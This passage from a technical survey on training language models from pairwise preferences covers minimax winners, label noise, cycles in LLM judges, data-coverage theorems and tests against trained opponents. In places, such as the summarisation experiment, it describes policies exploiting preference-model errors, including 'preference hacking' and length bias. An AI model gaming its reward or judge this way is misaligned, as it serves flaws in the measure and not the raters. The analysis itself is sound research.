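Every margin shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2η. The win rates of whole policies move towards one half by that factor too, so the minimax winner stays the same. If η is 0.2, a recorded probability can be wrong by 0.2, and the uniform-error bound guarantees a win rate of only 0.3, but the exact minimax winner still has a true worst-case win rate of one half.

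An approximate solution is affected, however. Because the noise shrinks exploitability along with the margins, the true exploitability is the measured value divided by 1 − 2η. If fitting the noisy preferences adds a further error of ε on some pairs, the true worst-case win rate is at least

1/2 − (δ + ε)/(1−2η).

The flips also strengthen the KL penalty. The equilibrium depends on the ratio of the margins to τ, so multiplying the margins by 1 − 2η has the same effect as dividing τ by 1 − 2η.

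| Flip rate η | A 60 percent preference becomes | True exploitability, relative to the measured value | Comparisons needed for the same precision | A penalty of 0.01 acts like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times as many | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.67 times | 2.8 times as many | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 54% | 2.5 times | 6.25 times as many | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 5 times | 25 times as many | 0.05 |

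The column for comparisons assumes closely matched responses, for which sampling error is largest.

The same factor appears in a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

[(1−η) × loss on the recorded label − η × loss on the reversed label] / (1−2η).

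On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on labels without flips. The correction requires a known flip rate η and fails at η = 0.5, when the labels contain no information. According to the guide, most real annotation has flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2. These rates would multiply exploitability by between 1.1 and 1.7. In a preference game without a KL penalty, the correction only rescales the margins, so a developer does not need it to find the minimax winner.

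### Errors that depend on the responses

A learned model that is biased toward length can change the minimax winner, because its errors differ between pairs. In the original cycle, P(A≻B) = 0.6, P(B≻C) = 0.7 and P(C≻A) = 0.9. Suppose C is much longer than A and B, which have the same length, and the learned model adds ten percentage points to C's win probability in every comparison. The learned probabilities are 0.6 for B over C and 1 for C over A.

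The minimax winner changes from (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) to (1/7, 5/7, 1/7). The error favours C, but C's weight stays the same. Weight moves from A to B because C now beats A by a larger margin and B is still the response that beats C. The new policy's true worst-case win rate is 0.486, so a bias of ten percentage points lowers the worst-case win rate by less than two points.

Once the bias exceeds 20 percentage points, C beats both A and B under the learned model, and the minimax winner always answers C. Raters prefer B to C 70 percent of the time, so the policy's true worst-case win rate drops to 0.30. At that threshold, the loss is as large as the uniform-error bound allows.

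More comparisons from the same biased source reduce the random error in each estimate but not the bias. If raters themselves prefer long answers, that preference is part of the true preferences, and the error is only the difference between the weight the learned model gives to length and the weight raters give it.

Mistaken clicks can also do harm if they are more common for some pairs than for others. As long as every flip rate is below one half, no majority changes direction, so a response that beats all the others remains the minimax winner. But if the preferences form a cycle, uneven flip rates can change the solution even when every majority keeps its direction. If raters reverse 40 percent of their judgements between C and A but make no other mistakes, the recorded preference for C over A falls from 0.9 to 0.58. The solution becomes about (0.53, 0.21, 0.26), which wins only 33 percent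 of comparisons with C under the true preferences.

### Self-play with flipped labels

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO, their self-play method, on simulated control tasks with randomly flipped preferences. A known reward determined which of two attempts was better, and the researchers reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. They compared SPO with a method that repeatedly refitted a reward model during training, with ten runs of each. SPO matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others.

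The label-flip analysis does not predict this difference, because random flips do not change the best policy. The difference comes from learning with a limited number of noisy comparisons. SPO typically scores each attempt against a queue of only 10 to 100 recent ones. With a queue of ten and a flip rate of 0.2, the flips alone add error to each score with a standard deviation of about 0.13 and shrink the differences between scores by 40 percent. A reward model can average over many comparisons of similar attempts, which Swamy and colleagues suggest is its advantage.

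The amount of data may also have affected the results. In the version without flips, SPO used about 1 million comparisons and the reward model used 2.5 million. The tasks also favoured the reward model because a single reward explained the preferences. Swamy and colleagues leave open whether a pairwise preference model, refitted during training, would give SPO the same averaging without assuming a single reward.

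These results concern noise that is equally likely to affect any pair. They give no evidence about systematic errors, which averaging would preserve.

### Are the cycles in language-model judges real?

Researchers have measured how often language-model judges produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took several groups of three models and had two older OpenAI models compare their answers to instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates for other judges on long answers to questions.

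These rates are hard to interpret because random mistakes also create cycles. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C and a judge reverses each pair independently with probability e. A cycle appears if the judge reverses only the comparison between A and C, or reverses both of the others and not that one. The chance of this is

e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e).

The cycle rate is 25 percent for a judge that guesses. The last column of the table shows the error rate at which random mistakes alone would produce the measured cycle rate.

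| Judge | Measured by | Share of triples with a cycle | Error rate that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% | 4–9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% | 30–35% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% | 5% |
| Llama-4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% | 19% |

The two sets of figures come from different questions and answers, so they can't be used to rank the judges. The error rates in the last column show that every cycle rate in the table is low enough for random mistakes to explain it, but they are not estimates of accuracy.

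Some of the evidence does point to mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were of similar quality, which is when a judge is most likely to err. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced almost as many cycles as guessing would, whatever the models' quality. Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They found no cycles between whole models when they averaged the verdicts over all instructions and both orders, but a few appeared when they showed each pair in a single random order.

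*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer preference cycles for GPT-4o than for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but the rate also depends on how researchers turn the judge's probabilities into a preference. A low cycle rate alone is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that gives each answer a single fixed score never produces a cycle, even if the scores are wrong.

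Asking the same question repeatedly is a better test, because random mistakes vary from one answer to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a model's choices could be explained by one underlying score per option, with independent noise added at every comparison. The researchers rejected this explanation for nearly all their datasets and concluded that sampling noise could not account for the intransitivity. One dataset, Moral Machine, consists of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. A model's choices in such dilemmas may differ from its verdicts on written answers, but the result makes it risky to assume that every cycle is noise.

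Some cleaning methods, such as the one in *Voting with the Graph* (2025), remove inconsistencies from a judge's comparisons on the assumption that a correct ranking exists and that most cycles are random errors. The paper acknowledges that a judge's error rate can vary between comparisons, and that answers with different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, can form a genuine cycle, in which case the method may remove valid preferences. Zhang and colleagues' checklist experiment is evidence for such cycles.

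A language model used as a judge can have cyclic preferences that human raters don't share. If it always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, repeating the comparisons will confirm the cycle, but people may still agree that A is best. Training on the judge's choices would then produce a policy that mixes the three answers, even though the raters would prefer A every time.

The uniform-error bound limits how far the worst-case win rate can fall below one half, whether a developer misses a real cycle or trains on a false one. In the original cycle, a developer who treats A's 60 percent preference over B as noise might change it to 50 percent. Always answering B then becomes a minimax winner, but its true worst-case win rate is 0.40, ten percentage points below one half. If the developer instead trains on a false cycle, the shortfall is at most the largest error in the learned probabilities.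 When the three answers are nearly tied and the errors are small, mixing them lowers the worst-case win rate very little.

The guarantee therefore depends on the size of the preference model's errors, which neither cycle rates nor ordinary accuracy figures measure. Suppose raters prefer one response in every pair 60 percent of the time. A learned model that predicts 60 percent for that response and one that predicts 90 percent both match 60 percent of individual judgements, but the second has an error of 0.3 on every pair.

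Agreement between model rankings is even less informative about individual pairs. When Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, the rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. But each model's position averages over many prompts and opponents, so large errors on particular answers can cancel out.

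To measure the preference model's error on a single pair directly, a developer would need about 385 independent raters, enough to estimate the true probability to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Repeating this for every pair is impossible, so the developer has to infer most of the probabilities from comparisons of other responses.

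## Which comparisons must the data contain?

Most preference probabilities can be inferred from other comparisons only if those comparisons carry information about the missing ones. If a single score explains every preference, a fixed dataset that covers some good responses can be enough. A minimax guarantee also requires data on how the policy's responses fare against each response that could beat them.

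### What a single score makes possible

Suppose raters follow a Bradley-Terry model, and a dataset compares only responses A and B, one of which has the highest score of all responses. Whichever wins more often is the best response, and if they tie, both are. The developer can therefore choose a response that no other response beats, even though the data leave out every response except A and B.

The theory of offline learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset, measures coverage with density ratios. If the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

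K(π) = the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses y drawn from π.

If the reference policy gives an answer 1 percent of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a coefficient of 100. Single-policy coverage means this coefficient is small for one good policy, even if the data cover other policies badly.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that single-policy coverage is enough under the Bradley-Terry model. With a suitable penalty weight, the paper's method, χPO, comes within about √(K(π)/n) of the expected reward of a policy π after n comparisons, ignoring factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log u with u + log u, where u = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

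The extra u adds a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows with the density ratio instead of its logarithm. Errors grow in a similar way, because a reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses can be wrong on π's responses by an amount proportional to √K(π). If π always gives a response with reference probability e^−20, its KL divergence is only 20, but K(π) is about 485 million. A KL penalty therefore penalizes leaving the data far too little.

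Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on text summarisation, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. With a penalty weight of 0.05 and one pass over the data, χPO won 56.5 percent of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8 percent, a difference within the margin of error. With a weight of 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6 percent and DPO won 0.5 percent. Part of the gap is due to χPO's stronger penalty at the same weight, but DPO's drop shows how much worse a policy can perform when it moves away from the responses in the data.

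### Two worlds behind the same data

When no single score can represent the preferences, the data must cover more than the best response. In an invented example, a dataset compares only A and B, which tie, and the missing comparisons with C could go one of two ways.

| | P(A≻B) | P(A≻C) | P(B≻C) | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | always A |
| World 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | always B |

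In each world, the minimax winner gives a response that the data cover as well as possible. But the data look the same in both worlds, so no number of additional comparisons of A with B would show which of the two to choose.

| Policy | Worst-case win rate in world 1 | In world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half A, half B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Always C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
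| 2/7 A, 2/7 B, 3/7 C | 0.414 | 0.414 |

No policy guarantees a higher win rate across both worlds than the last one. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a policy answers A, B and C. Against an opponent that always answers A, its win rate in world 1 is 0.5 − 0.2c. Against an opponent that always answers C, its win rate is 0.7a + 0.5c in world 1 and 0.7b + 0.5c in world 2. The lower of these two is at most their average, 0.35 + 0.15c. As c rises, the first limit, 0.5 − 0.2c, falls and the second, 0.35 + 0.15c, rises, so the best guarantee is where they meet, at c = 3/7.

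A few comparisons between A and C would show which world is the true one. A always loses to C in world 2, so a single win for A proves that world 1 is the true one. In world 1, A would have less than a 1 percent chance of losing four comparisons in a row.

### The impossibility theorem

Huang and colleagues turn this kind of example into a general limit in their Theorem 7.1. They construct two preference games and one data-collecting policy. In both games, some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2 on every response, which is excellent single-policy coverage. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the games, even if the algorithm knows which two games are possible. Their gap is on the −1 to +1 scale, so 1/8 corresponds to an exploitability of 1/32, or an average worst-case win rate of at most 0.469.

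The construction has two games with the same four responses, a, b, c and d. The data never include d, and the other three tie with one another in both games. In the first game, d ties with a, always beats b and always loses to c, so always answering a is a minimax winner. In the second, d ties with b and always beats a and c, so always answering b is a minimax winner.

The proof shows that every policy does badly in at least one game. If the policy gives a or c at least a quarter of the time, an opponent that always answers d exploits it in the second game. Otherwise, it gives b or d more than three quarters of the time. In the first game, d beats b and c beats d, so an opponent that always answers d or one that always answers c exploits it. In either case, the duality gap is at least 1/2, so the worst-case win rate is at most 0.375. The 1/8 in the theorem is smaller because Huang and colleagues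 finish the proof with a general statistical inequality that is not tight here.

An ordinary language model gives every text some positive probability, so the data would eventually include d, but the dataset might have to be very large. If the reference policy gives d probability e^−20, we would need to sample about 240 million pairs from it for a single prompt before d could be expected to appear once.

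### Comparing the winner with every challenger

The coverage that minimax guarantees usually require is called unilateral coverage. The name refers to one player changing strategy while the other keeps playing the minimax winner. For a minimax winner π*, Huang and colleagues define the coefficient as

K_uni = the largest value of [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] × [π*(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)]

over all prompts, all pairs of responses and all challenging policies π. Suppose the minimax winner always gives a response with reference probability 1/10, and the rarest challenger has probability 1/1,000. The single-policy coefficient is then 10, but the unilateral one is 10,000.

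Unilateral coverage still requires much less than accuracy on every pair. If one response out of 1,000 beats all the others, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs involve it, and the data can omit comparisons between two losing responses. But the developer doesn't know in advance which response wins, and so doesn't know which 999 pairs to collect.

Huang and colleagues also give a method for preference games, iterative χPO, with a somewhat weaker requirement. It fits a preference model to the data, runs self-play with the χ² penalty, and outputs the average policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the bound on implicit rewards, its duality gap is at most of order

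s(K) + K(1/√n + 1/√m), for any K of at least 1.

Here n is the number of labelled comparisons and m is the number of unlabelled response pairs, which are easy to generate. s(K) is the strongest challenger's win margin minus that of the strongest challenger within χ² divergence K of the reference policy. The data can therefore leave out some strong challengers if they cover another that is nearly as strong. In the two-world example, C is the only strong challenger, so s(K) stays large.

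The χ² penalty also limits how far training can move the policy from the reference policy. With a weight of 0.01, iterative χPO is designed to keep every response at most 101 times as likely as under the reference policy. A KL penalty of the same weight can allow a factor of e^100.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

When several preference models are plausible given the data, a pessimistic method evaluates each policy under the one least favourable to it. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the game with a KL penalty.

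The method starts with N candidate preference models and finds the one, P̂, that makes the recorded choices most likely. It then keeps every candidate whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the recorded pairs, total at most log(N/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. These models form an ambiguity set, also called a version space. The method then picks the policy with the highest penalised win rate in the worst case over all opponents and all models in the set.

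With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's exploitability in the penalised game is at most

4√(2K log(N/δ)/n).

The coverage term K is the largest ratio, over candidate models and opponents, of a model's squared error on the equilibrium policy's win rate against an opponent to its average squared error on the kind of pairs in the data. Because the maximum covers every opponent of the equilibrium policy, this is again a form of unilateral coverage. With a million candidate models, δ = 0.05 and K = 10, reducing the bound to 0.05 takes about 2.2 million comparisons.

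In the two-world example, the two worlds agree on every recorded pair but disagree about C. The ambiguity set therefore contains both however large n is, K is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic choice would be the mixture that guarantees 0.414. If the set allowed any probability for the comparisons with C, the best guarantee would fall to 0.25, achieved by a policy that answers C half the time.

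Pessimism about rewards steers a policy away from responses outside the data. In a game, however, the pessimistic policy may often give an untested response, because it can tie with a possible challenger by giving the same response. A developer who worries that untested responses are unsafe would have to rely on the KL penalty or an outright ban on such responses to prevent this.

The method is also hard to run. Huang and colleagues point out that it must construct an explicit set of plausible preference models and solve a maximin problem over that set. For neural networks, nobody can list the models that fit the data.

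### A faster rate without pessimism

The KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary in theory, according to Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*. Their method fits a single preference model by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the penalised game for that model. With η = 1/τ, its duality gap in the penalised game is at most of order

(η + η³) K_uni log(N/δ)/n.

Ten times as much data therefore reduces this bound tenfold, while the pessimistic bound falls only by a factor of about 3.2.

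The faster rate comes from two properties of the penalised game. First, the distance between the learned equilibrium and the true one is at most proportional to the error in win rates against the true equilibrium policy. Errors about pairs of other responses cancel because of antisymmetry. Second, near the equilibrium, the loss grows with the square of this distance. Least squares typically has an error of about 1/√n, so the loss is about 1/n.

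A small penalty makes the bound much worse. The table shows the factor η + η³ and roughly how large n must be before the faster bound is tighter than the pessimistic one. The last column assumes that the constants in both bounds equal 1 and that their coverage terms are equal.

| τ | η + η³ | Comparisons needed, as a multiple of K log(N/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,010 | about 1 million |
| 0.05 | 8,020 | about 64 million |
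| 0.01 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

For the small penalties common in language-model training, the faster rate is therefore mostly of theoretical interest. The paper also covers self-play on the fitted model. After T rounds, the last policy has the same statistical bound plus an optimisation error of order η/√T. With the constants in the paper's lemmas, reducing that error to 0.01 at τ = 0.1 would take about 580 million rounds.

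Dropping pessimism does not relax the coverage requirement. Zhang and colleagues still assume that the data cover the equilibrium policy against every deviation, and they cite a 2022 result by Cui and Du that offline learning in two-player zero-sum games needs such coverage in the worst case. In the two-world example, both worlds would fit the data equally well under least squares, so the method would pick one arbitrarily and compute its equilibrium.

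### Corrupted and private labels

Coverage theorems normally assume that each label records the rater's actual choice. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows for two kinds of interference. Under Huber corruption, each label comes from an arbitrary source with probability α. Under local privacy, the system deliberately flips some labels before the developer sees them, so that no one can be sure what a given rater chose. With privacy parameter ε, a label stays unflipped with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent for ε = 1 and 62 percent for ε = 0.5.

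The method replaces χPO's logarithmic loss with a squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the model gives a probability of 0.999 to one response and the label says the other won, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 and the squared loss is just under 1. A false label can therefore do only limited damage. To correct for privacy, the method scores labels as −1 or +1 and multiplies them by

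c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which undoes the flips on average, as in the corrected DPO loss.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, Zhou and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/√n when labels are randomly flipped, and they require only single-policy coverage. For general preferences, an iterative version of their method has guarantees similar to those of iterative χPO, including under corruption and privacy constraints.

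Corruption can cause a larger error if it comes after the privacy flips than if it comes before them. If it comes before, the correction recovers the average of the corrupted labels, and the estimated preference probability is off by at most α. If it comes after, the correction also multiplies the false labels by c, and the error can reach α(1 + c)/2. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, these limits are 0.05 and 0.127. More data doesn't reduce either error. A developer who expects tampering should therefore protect the labels most carefully after the privacy step.

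But better labels cannot replace missing comparisons. In the two-world example, even perfect labels would show only that A and B tie.

### Collecting comparisons during training

If the developer can ask raters for new comparisons, the initial data need not cover every challenger. Ye and colleagues give an online method with two policies. In each round, the main policy is the equilibrium for the current preference model. The method chooses the other policy, called the enhancer, as the opponent for which plausible preference models disagree most about the main policy's win rate, relative to their disagreement on past data. Raters then compare the two policies' responses, and the developer refits the model.

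In the two-world example, if the main policy mixed A and B, the enhancer would choose C, because the worlds differ only on C. The first batch of comparisons would then almost certainly reveal the true world.

Their theorem guarantees that at least one round produces a policy within any chosen error of the penalised equilibrium. The number of rounds depends on the eluder coefficient, which replaces the coverage term and measures how often new comparisons can still be hard to predict from earlier ones. It is small for simple classes of preference models but may be very large for neural networks.

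Ordinary iterative training also collects new responses, but only from the current policy, which is why its regret can grow exponentially in 1/τ. In the example that Nan and colleagues construct to prove this, with n comparisons in each of T rounds, the duality gap stays above a constant with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4τ)).

With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, this covers training runs of up to about 900 million comparisons. With τ = 0.02, it covers only about 3,400, and with τ = 0.1, it has no practical effect. The exponential barrier is therefore a problem only when the penalty is weak enough to let the equilibrium depend on responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

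The paper's method, ENPO, avoids the exponential dependence by adding an explorer, a policy chosen to expose poorly covered parts of the game. Each new comparison pairs a response from the explorer with one from an earlier version of the trained policy. A separate term in the loss rewards the new policy for keeping its predecessor's recent responses likely, which stabilises training during exploration. A theoretical variant achieves total regret of order log T but requires extra optimisation steps.

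Assumptions about the structure of preferences can do some of the same work. In Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, each response has a known list of d features, φ(y), and

P(y≻y′) = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)).

Here μ turns a number into a probability, and Θ is a d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Unlike a model that gives each text a single score, this model can represent cycles. With d = 100 features, Θ has 4,950 independent unknowns, regardless of the number of texts.

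With two features, Θ has one unknown number. If A and B tie and their feature lists are not multiples of each other, that number must be zero, so C ties with both. This rules out both worlds. With three features, a tie between A and B no longer forces C to tie with them, and the data must contain more varied responses.

Lee and colleagues prove that a simple method, which always plays the equilibrium of its current estimate, has total regret of order

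ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min

after T comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. C_min depends on the available responses and reflects how well their features cover the space. The result holds for a wide range of penalties, not just KL. It doesn't contradict the exponential barrier, because the feature assumption rules out a rare response about which all other responses are uninformative. But the bound is loose for rich feature sets: with d = 100, the factor d⁴ is 100 million. It also takes the features as given, while a language model has to learn them.

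### What is practical when answers are free text?

Adequate coverage of free text looks unattainable when measured by density ratios. Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF run in which the average density ratio between the trained and starting models exceeded e^25. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the responses of two Gemma models, one of which might supply training data for the other. They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings.

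That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. Density ratios give only an upper limit on the coverage term in the theorem. The term itself depends on how much two plausible preference models can disagree about the missing pairs, and a model that treats rewordings alike can learn about one wording from another. When density ratios are large, they can't provide a simple proof of the guarantee, but the preference model may still generalise well.

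The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Ye and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as a pairwise preference model, using data with little mathematics or coding. It still picked the better answer in 94.8 percent of reasoning tests, compared with 87.8 percent for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, both models were right only about 65 percent of the time.

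Collecting new data seems to help in practice. Ye and colleagues ran three rounds of their online method, starting from a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model and retraining the preference model each time. The final model won 78 percent of comparisons with the best offline model trained by the same basic algorithm. A larger preference model both labeled the training data and judged these comparisons, but the online model also did better on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, with 17.7 percent against 9.4 percent. The online method collected more comparisons as well as different ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of exploration.

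The practical enhancer is also much weaker than the one in the theorem. It samples four responses from the main policy and keeps the winner of a small tournament, so no response can become more than four times as likely as before. It finds better versions of the policy's usual responses, but not responses that the policy almost never produces.

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), whose regression scheme inspired the updates in iterative χPO, gives a guarantee with the same limit. Its method competes with any policy that the accumulated data cover, so the choice of what to collect determines which competitors the guarantee includes. A developer can widen that set by collecting competing responses from other models, from earlier versions of the policy, and from prompts that ask for a different length, format or line of argument.

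People must judge at least some of these new pairs. If a fixed preference model judges them all, the new responses add no information about the raters' preferences. A model that wrongly predicts that C loses to both A and B will repeat the mistake no matter how often training samples C.

Comparing the current policy with each kind of challenger is feasible when comparing all kinds with one another is not. With 50 kinds, it takes 50 matchups, while comparing the challengers with one another takes 1,225. Estimating all 50 average win rates to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence that all are that accurate, takes about 1,080 human comparisons per matchup, or 54,000 in total. Because a mixture's win rate is the weighted average of its components' win rates, the estimates also cover any fixed mixture of the 50. They do not cover kinds of answer left out of the 50 or an opponent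 that picks the best kind for each prompt, and they go out of date as training changes the policy.

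## Do trained language models hold up against strong opponents in tests?

A developer cannot compute a language model's worst-case win rate exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 different 200-token answers to a single prompt. Researchers therefore test trained models against a few opponents. Models trained by self-play usually beat their starting models by a wide margin, but the tests rarely include an opponent trained to find the trained model's weaknesses.

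### What a test win rate can show

A policy's win rate against one opponent is only an upper bound on its worst-case win rate, subject to sampling error, so a policy that beats every opponent in the test may still lose to an untested one.

The easiest opponent to set up is a fixed baseline, such as the starting model. Different teams can compare results by using the same baseline, but a policy can beat it almost every time and still be easy for other models to beat. A pool of trained policies is a harder test because one of them may happen to exploit a weakness in the policy being tested.

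The most direct test is to freeze the policy π and train a new opponent against it. The developer rewards the opponent for each answer y′ according to P(y′≻π), the chance that y′ beats an answer from π. Since π no longer changes, this is ordinary reward-based training. If the opponent wins a share q of comparisons, π's worst-case win rate is at most 1 − q. The true rate may be lower, because the opponent's training can get stuck, or a KL penalty can stop it from finding a rare answer that would often beat π.

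Testing against strong opponents is unnecessary in a game small enough to compute the worst case exactly. Wang and colleagues measure the duality gap of several training methods on Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, but report win rates and benchmark scores for their language models.

If the preference model used in training also judges the test, the test can't reveal that model's errors. A different automated judge can reveal some of them but may share others, such as a bias toward long answers. Only human judgements can test whether the guarantee holds for human raters, but all the main comparisons below use automated judges.

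### Fourteen summarisation models as a small game

In 2023, Munos and colleagues compared an unusually large pool of policies, though the models were small by current standards. The pool contained a starting model and 13 policies trained from it to summarise Reddit posts. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, enough to estimate a win rate to within 2.3 percentage points. Training used a separate, much smaller preference model.

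Most of the policies came from Nash-MD, which trains a policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. The number after the name is the starting model's weight in that blend. At 0 the method is plain self-play, and at 1 the policy trains only to beat the starting model. The table shows six of the trained policies and each one's lowest win rate against any of the 14 policies.

| Policy | Against the starting model | Against the reward-trained model | Against Nash-MD 0.125 | Lowest in the pool |
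|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained (RLHF) | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| Self-play | 0.983 | 0.489 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Nash-MD 0.125 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Nash-MD 0.375 | 0.987 | 0.561 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Nash-MD 0.625 | 0.982 | 0.436 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Trained only to beat the starting model | 0.943 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

Every trained policy beats the starting model at least 94 percent of the time, so win rates against that model barely separate the policies. Nash-MD 0.125 and Nash-MD 0.625 have the same win rate against it, yet Nash-MD 0.125 wins 64 percent of their direct comparisons. The policy trained only to beat the starting model does so 94.3 percent of the time but wins 14.8 percent of comparisons with the reward-trained model.

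Nash-MD 0.125 beats every other policy in the pool. Its narrowest win is against Nash-MD 0.375, with a win rate of 0.530. The minimax winner of this 14-policy game therefore uses Nash-MD 0.125 every time. But this result depends on the pool. Without Nash-MD 0.125, Nash-MD 0.375 would beat all the others and appear to have a worst-case win rate of one half. Including Nash-MD 0.125 lowers that figure to 0.470, and a fifteenth policy could likewise lower Nash-MD 0.125's worst-case win rate below one half.

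The pool also contains a cycle. The reward-trained model beats the self-play model, which beats a policy that averages weights from earlier stages of training, which in turn beats the reward-trained model. Each win rate is only about 51%, and the margin over 50% is smaller than the sampling error, so the cycle may not be real.

The results also depend on the judge. Munos and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the training preference model as judge, using 1,000 comparisons per pair. Nash-MD 0.125 was again unbeaten, but its win rate against the reward-trained model was 0.769, compared with 0.598 under PaLM 2. Self-play clearly beat the reward-trained model under the training preference model, with a win rate of 0.741, but had no lead under PaLM 2, where its win rate was 0.489.

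Strangely, the policy trained only to beat the starting model is the worst of the 13 at doing so. Even under the training preference model, its win rate against the starting model is 0.933, compared with 0.986 for Nash-MD 0.125. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy overfitted to its single opponent. Overfitting could explain why it loses to other policies, but not why it does worse than they do against the opponent it trained on, when judged by the preference model it trained with.

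The KL penalty is one possible explanation. At its weight of 0.008, an extra five percentage points of win rate offset the penalty on only 6.25 units of extra divergence from the starting model. Training may also have slowed once the policy was winning almost every comparison. Whatever the cause, a policy trained against one fixed opponent can fall well short of the highest win rate possible against that opponent, so if a single trained opponent fails to beat a policy, that is weak evidence that the policy is hard to beat.

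Munos and colleagues describe PaLM 2 as a stand-in for human judges and say that the experiment was meant to illustrate the method, not to prove it superior. The reward-trained policy learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, which was slightly more accurate on test data, at about 78 percent against 76 for the reward model. The team used the same settings for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one, and did not correct for the length of the summaries.

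### An opponent that revises its answers

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) comes closer to testing a policy against a trained exploiter. Its method trains one model both as a Leader, which answers the prompt, and as a Follower, which reads that answer and tries to write a better one. The method rewards the Leader for answers that are hard for the Follower to beat.

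The minimax guarantee does not cover the advantage an opponent gains by reading an answer before replying. But the Follower can also revise its own Leader's answer without seeing the competing answer. Together, the two roles then form an ordinary policy that responds in two turns, which falls within the guarantee. Pásztor and colleagues compared this two-turn policy with Nash-MD at three model sizes.

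| Parameters in the starting model | Leader's win rate against Nash-MD | Follower's win rate against Nash-MD | Upper bound on Nash-MD's worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.594 | 0.406 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.377 | 0.511 | 0.489 |
| 3 billion | 0.362 | 0.493 | 0.500 |

At the smallest size, Nash-MD's exploitability is at least 0.094 under this judge. At the largest, the Follower fails to beat Nash-MD, so we know only that Nash-MD's worst-case win rate is at most one half, which is true of every policy. Larger Nash-MD models may be harder to exploit, but the Follower may also have been undertrained. Pásztor and colleagues stopped the three-billion-parameter runs at 2,000 steps to save computing power, while the Leader was still improving.

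With the smallest model, they also let the Follower read and revise Nash-MD's own answers. The Follower won 60.0 percent of these comparisons, almost the same as the 59.4 percent it won without seeing the answers. The judge's preferences among 20 answers to each prompt contained cycles on 57 percent of prompts. If the Follower had been exploiting such cycles, seeing Nash-MD's answer should have helped it considerably. It therefore seems to have won mainly because it had practised improving a draft.

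All these win rates come from the preference model used in training, which had serious weaknesses. It scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the preference probability was the share of these five criteria on which an answer did at least as well as the other answer. Lower complexity and verbosity counted as better, which favoured short, simple answers, and the comparison did not correct for length. On held-out data, the scoring model for verbosity was 78 percent accurate, but those for correctness, helpfulness and coherence were only 59 to 61 percent accurate.

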